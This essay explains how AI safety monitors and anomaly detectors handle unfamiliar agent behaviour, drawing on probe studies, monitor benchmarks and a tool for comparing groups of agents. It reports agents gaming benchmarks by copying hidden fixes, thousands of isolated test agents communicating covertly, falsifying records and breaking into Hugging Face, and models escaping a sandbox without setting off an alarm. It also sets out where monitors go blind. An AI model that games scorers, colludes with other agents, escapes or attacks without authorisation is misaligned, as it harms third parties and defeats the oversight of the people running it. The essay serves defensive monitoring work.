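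Using more detectors raises the chance of a false alarm. If k independent detectors each wrongly flag a share a of normal inputs, the chance that at least one flags a given normal input is 1 − (1 − a)^k. To keep that chance at 5%, each detector's false-alarm rate has to be 1 − 0.95^(1/k).

| Detectors | Combined false alarms at 5% each | Rate for each that gives 5% combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
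| 2 | 9.8% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 0.26% |

Real detectors often raise false alarms on the same inputs, which lowers the combined rate. Five detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of normal inputs can together wrongly flag at most 5%, even if their false alarms never overlap.

Stricter thresholds also mean more misses. Suppose each detector's scores follow a bell curve on normal data, and foreign inputs score 2.5 standard deviations higher on one of five detectors, with the same spread. That detector catches 80% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate but only 57% at a 1% rate. If they score 5 standard deviations higher, it still catches more than 99% at the stricter threshold. Combining detectors therefore causes few extra misses when every large shift produces a very high score on at least one of them.

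Adding the scores works less well for this purpose. Suppose an input scores 3 standard deviations above average on one detector and exactly average on four others. If the detectors are independent, the total is only 3/√5, or about 1.3, standard deviations above its average, which is too low to flag at a 5% false-alarm rate. A separate 1% threshold for each detector, at about 2.3 standard deviations, would flag the input.

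*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that adding a Mahalanobis score to the classifier's confidence helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on unfamiliar plants and animals or on ImageNet-OOD. The paper doesn't test flagging an input when either score is high. Neither way of combining scores can help if all the detectors miss the same inputs. For example, four confidence scores all did poorly on the striped pictures because they relied on the outputs of the same overconfident classifier.

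## What does this mean for catching new kinds of dangerous behaviour in deployed AI systems?

Companies now let AI agents write code, run commands and browse the web for hours at a time, and they rely on monitors to notice when something goes wrong. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. Some of these will be of kinds that nobody has seen before, and the failures of OOD detectors suggest a worrying argument about them:

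1. Some detectors miss large departures from their training data, even when they catch smaller ones.
2. Behaviour that is both new and dangerous is a large departure from the training data.
3. So monitors may miss dangerous behaviour just when it matters most.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because detectors miss only certain large shifts and the premises give no reason to think that new dangerous behaviour is among them. Both premises are also weaker than they look.

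### Do deployed monitors have this fault?

The most severe reversals come from detectors that score how unfamiliar an image is, and nearly all of these reversals involve changes in the image's appearance rather than its meaning. This is mildly reassuring, because an agent's dangerous behaviour is presumably unusual in what the agent does rather than in how its text looks. However, photographs of unfamiliar objects are very different from an agent's actions.

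Most monitors of language models look for harmful behaviour rather than measure how unusual an input is. Some are language models that read a transcript and judge whether it contains misbehaviour. Others are probes, which learn from labelled examples to tell harmful activations from harmless ones. A monitor that can work out why deleting a company's backups is harmful doesn't need to have seen an agent delete them by the same method before.

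Probes can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, but for a different reason. A linear probe computes a sum of an input's features, using fixed weights, and flags the input if the sum is above a threshold. Suppose a probe has learned to use only one feature, on which harmless requests in the training data score about −2 and harmful ones about +2, and its threshold is 0. A new kind of harmful request scores −1 on that feature but lies 30 units from all the training data on a second feature, which the probe ignores. The probe doesn't flag the request, and wouldn't if the distance were 3 units or 300. The low score means only that the request lacks the signs of harm the probe learned from its training examples.

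### Ordinary steps and harmless oddities

Whether new misbehaviour counts as a large shift depends on the unit of measurement. In SWE-bench, a benchmark where agents have to fix real software bugs, some agents found the official fix in the project's saved history and copied it. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed one of these actions to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether it was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step", and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

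The judge's view was reasonable, because programmers look through a project's history every day. The shift is close to zero when measured one action at a time, and is large only when measured by how the agent arrived at its answer. A monitor that judges each action separately has hardly any shift to detect, so if it misses this behaviour, it has not failed on a large shift.

Most unusual behaviour, on the other hand, does no harm. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, point out that an unusual camera image may be harmless to a robot while a familiar one may come just before a failure. They altered the images that a simulated robot arm received. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the arm's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 attempts, but rescaling the colours, at the same nominal strength, caused no failures at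 all. (That second result is hard to explain, since the arm failed 43 times with unaltered images.)

Detectors of unusual actions are less useful when many harmless actions are also unusual. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10,000 are unusual and 10 are dangerous, and that all the dangerous ones are unusual. A perfect detector of unusual actions then raises 10,000 alarms a day, and only one in a thousand is for a dangerous action. At a minute per alarm, checking them takes 167 hours of work a day. Such detectors are still useful where dangerous behaviour comes with an obvious sign, as with backdoors that respond to a fixed tag.

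### Trained monitors on cases they were not trained on

Experiments are needed to find out how well a trained monitor handles new kinds of misbehaviour. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2025, and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

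They trained the probes on short attacks and on conversations that become malicious over several turns. Three kinds of attack appeared only in the final test: very long inputs, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse), and attacks that another model had reworded. When choosing the threshold, they weighted false alarms on everyday requests ten times as heavily as misses. The table gives the share of attacks missed. The last column shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to act as a monitor.

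| Kind of attack | In the probes' training data? | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Over several turns | Yes | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70% | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Reworded | No | 48% | 43% | 42% | 21% |
| Very long inputs | No | 99% | 88% | 3% | 6% |

The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each part of the input, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks in very long inputs. It missed so many in long inputs because it averages its scores, and an average over a huge input carries little information about any one part. The selected probe uses the highest-scoring short stretch instead. It missed only 3% of attacks in very long inputs, although it had not trained on long inputs either. Its false alarm rate on long harmless inputs rose from zero to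 about 1%. Training the attention probe on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

Whether a kind of attack was in the training data is a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, a kind it had trained on, but only 2% of jailbreaks, which were not in its training data. The prompted language model's miss rates varied less, from 6% to 21% across all kinds of attack.

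Training a monitor on known misbehaviour can also make it worse at catching kinds it hasn't seen. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of them misbehaviour and half matching harmless responses. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on insecure code and similar violations. Its miss rate on new examples of the same kind fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code, where a model exploits a loophole to appear to have done a task. Even after training on all 153,581 of their training examples, the monitor missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training.

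Part of this may be because the monitor flags fewer examples overall, not because it is worse at telling good from bad, since training on the full set also lowered false alarms. The monitors answer only yes or no, and a score for each example would settle the matter. Training on sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken view, had the opposite effect. Misses fell almost everywhere, but false alarms rose to between 64% and 93%, which makes the monitor useless.

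In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) left out one of 13 benchmarks at a time, trained a probe for malicious inputs on the rest, and measured how well it ranked malicious inputs from the missing benchmark above a shared set of harmless ones. Fomin had earlier found that the AUROC of such classifiers is 8 to 16 points lower on left-out datasets than on new examples from the datasets they were trained on. The usual way of testing monitors, on new examples from familiar datasets, therefore overstates how well they will detect new attacks.

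The proposed remedy is to add a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and to read the activations at that point. This raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points and helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC on one dataset rose from 80% to 90%. Asking the model to sort the message into undefined classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking whether it was malicious. Telling the model only to read carefully did not help on average, and lowered AUROC on one dataset from 83% to 63%.

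Mahato and Ren found a larger drop with their robot. They trained a probe to recognise the moments before a failure using images partly covered by a black rectangle, and it reached an AUROC of 97% on such images. The same probe reached 69% on failures that followed a shaking camera. It also gave too many warnings for practical use, averaging more than three per run on unaltered images.

All these tests may overestimate how well detectors would catch new kinds of misbehaviour. The "unseen" kinds are ones the researchers had thought of and kept out of the training data. Behaviour that nobody has thought of can't be in a benchmark, and it may well be harder to catch than the kinds that were tested.

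### A decline is not a reversal

Most of these results show that a trained classifier does worse on data unlike its training examples, which is usual. A reversal occurs when a detector meant to flag departures from the training data finds large departures harder to detect than small ones. The equivalent for a harm monitor would be catching mild misbehaviour but missing severe misbehaviour of the same kind. The attention probe's trouble with long inputs isn't an example of this, because a longer input makes the request less familiar in form but no more dangerous.

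Probes can often classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, which makes them candidates for catching a model that lies. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, measured in detail how these probes get worse as statements become less familiar. They made ordinary statements less familiar by adding typos, changing the word order, negating them or translating them into French and Spanish, and used the model's perplexity to measure unfamiliarity. Perplexity can be misleading, for example on repetitive text, but when they checked it on a model with public training data, it closely tracked how often the statements' phrases occur in that data.

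Three kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B all had an AUROC of at least 96% on simple true-or-false statements. On every dataset and model tested, AUROC fell as the statements became less familiar, most steeply on exam questions. Larger models were no more robust, and may have been less so.

The team trained a new probe for each altered set of statements, so these probes had already seen the kind of input they were tested on. True and false statements had become less distinct in the model's activations. A developer who collected more unusual examples to train the probe would therefore recover only part of the lost performance.

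If a monitor becomes steadily less accurate as inputs get further from its training data, an anomaly score can indicate when to stop trusting it, and the system can send those cases to a person. The score is useful for this even though it is a poor measure of danger. But if the score reverses and marks the strangest cases as familiar, this check would fail as well.

There is little sign of a true reversal in monitors of harm. In AutoMonitor-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, the 22 models missed explicit safety violations least often, while sycophancy, which distorts an answer without any single incriminating passage, was much harder to detect. But this result compares different kinds of misbehaviour. None of these studies tests one kind at steadily increasing severity, which would settle the question.

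### Looking for differences between groups of agents

A monitor that needs examples of misbehaviour can't be relied on to find a kind that nobody has described. Zhong and colleagues built a tool, Hodoscope, that doesn't need such examples. It compares groups of agents, such as different models on the same benchmark, and shows a person what one group does that the others don't.

The tool first splits each agent's run into single actions. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out details of the particular project. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and a standard method places all of them on a flat map, with similar actions close together. For each group g, the tool then estimates how densely its actions fill each point p of the map, and computes

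Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − average of f(p) over the other groups,

where f_g is the density for group g. Suppose there are five models and each runs tests in 20% of its actions. The difference there is zero, however common the action is. If searching a project's history makes up 5% of one model's actions and 0.1% of each of the others', the difference is 4.9 points and the spot stands out. The tool can also rank actions for review, favouring large differences and actions unlike those already chosen, so that the reviewer doesn't read fifty copies of the same thing.

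This led to a new discovery in Commit0, a benchmark whose makers remove code from a software library and have agents rewrite it. The makers had left the original code in the library's version history. On the map, one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of actions that searched this history. When the benchmark's maintainers removed the history and reran the tests, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. MiniMax-M2.5's runs also went from about 6 minutes to 23, because it had to write the code itself.

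Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. The table gives averages over ten trials.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
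| Actions least like the other groups' | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The third row is the closest here to ordinary anomaly detection. On SWE-bench it did worse than reading actions at random, even though the researchers tuned it using the right answers. It favours one-off oddities, while the cheating formed a dense cluster of similar actions. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the results without it also varied a lot from trial to trial. The cheating on SWE-bench and ImpossibleBench was already known, so the method found something new only on Commit0.

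Zhong and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the tool. It needs a sensible comparison group, and if every group misbehaves equally often, there is no difference to detect. Misbehaviour in a single run is too rare to form a cluster. A person still has to decide whether a distinctive habit is cheating or only a different way of working. And because the tool needs a collection of finished runs, it can't stop the first case of a new kind of misbehaviour.

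Its findings can be given to an ordinary monitor as examples, with mixed results. Six examples of cheating raised the AUROC of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, from 62% to 68%. With the same examples, the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made GPT-5.4-mini focus on particular patterns, which resembles what training did to the monitor in AutoMonitor-Bench.

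### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well models can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

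The incident was dangerous, and OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Yet much of it consisted of ordinary steps. For example, the agents built their main message board using only the permissions they needed to install software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to list what detected the agents.

| Date (2026) | What noticed something | What followed |
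|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know how significant the boards were |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many network connections | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
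| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an overloaded server | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, then rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual requests involving account permissions | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the break-in the next day |

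The report mentions no alert at OpenAI during the break-in, from 11 to 13 July. Monitors that read the agents' written reasoning had mainly covered coding work inside the company, not research tests like this one. OpenAI reports that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and METR found that they knew the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI tested the monitor on a known case, after learning what to look for.

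The incident therefore gives little support to the idea that monitors fail because behaviour is too strange. Conventional security tools raised alarms about port sweeps, a server failure and odd account activity, all familiar signs of trouble. But the monitor most likely to recognise the behaviour was not applied to it, and people who saw part of it judged that it could continue. That judgement does have something to do with novelty. OpenAI observes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which makes it easy to mistake for something harmless.

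The investigation also shows how hard this material is to review, even with hindsight. METR used language models to search about 1,300 transcripts for signs that agents had falsified their records. The search found 96 such transcripts but missed others, including one from the agent that had started the main message board. METR's remit did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, so the only account of that is OpenAI's own.

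### Stronger agents and more complex escapes

Monitors can also become less effective because agents get better, even if the agents do nothing unfamiliar. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports this trend from tests of models before their release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

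凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes one test that bears on the size of a departure from training data. Researchers told models to try to get out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The Mythos model refused in 64% of all runs, so its undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total.

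The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. This fits the usual pattern, in which more conspicuous behaviour is easier to detect, and is the opposite of what we would expect if larger departures from training data were harder to detect. But this is only one test, and complex actions are not necessarily novel.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning, such as the one OpenAI now relies on, has less to read when the model can do more without writing. GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

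### Running a monitor with this in mind

Test sets for monitors usually concentrate on subtle cases, on the assumption that a monitor that catches those will also catch more blatant ones. This assumption is usually right, but checking it takes little effort. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds using data that contained only short inputs, so that data could not have revealed the attention probe's 88% miss rate on long ones. They left long inputs out on purpose, to see how the probes would generalise. A better test set changes one property at a time, such as length, language or the number of agents involved, and includes values that seem absurd. Evaluators should report results for each value separately, because an average can hide a complete failure at one of them.

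The number of extreme cases also matters. If a monitor catches all n of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 10% for 30 cases and 1% for 300.

A low anomaly score is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector gives low scores to 95% of harmless runs and 40% of dangerous ones. A run with a low score still has about one chance in 24,000 of being dangerous, so the score only cuts the risk by a little more than half. Now suppose the dangerous runs are of a new kind that looks more normal to the detector than harmless runs do, and 99% of them get low scores. A low-scoring run then has about one chance in 9,600 of being dangerous, slightly more than the original one in 10,000.

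The same caution applies to chains of monitors. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using a probe for the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of inputs, to a language model. This is a sensible way to save money, but the language model never checks the inputs that the probe confidently passes, and the probe may well confidently pass a kind of harm it hasn't learned to recognise. Sending a random share of the passed inputs to the language model would reveal such misses. Running every monitor on every input would also reveal them, but it would produce more false alarms.

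People should also read some of what no monitor flagged. If a share f of the unflagged runs contains a problem, a random sample of n runs includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1%, reading 300 random runs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example. If f is one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 runs, which is more than most teams will read. Random review therefore works for problems that are common but unrecognised, like the cheating on ImpossibleBench, which made up 1.1% of actions and took an average of 91 random picks to find. A ranking like Hodoscope's finds such problems much faster. A random sample is still worth having because, unlike the ranking, it also gives a fair estimate of how much the monitors miss.

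None of this helps if the person reading the sample notices something odd but doesn't act on it, as happened at OpenAI in June. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule suits unfamiliar behaviour because teams don't have to work out what the agents are doing before stopping them.
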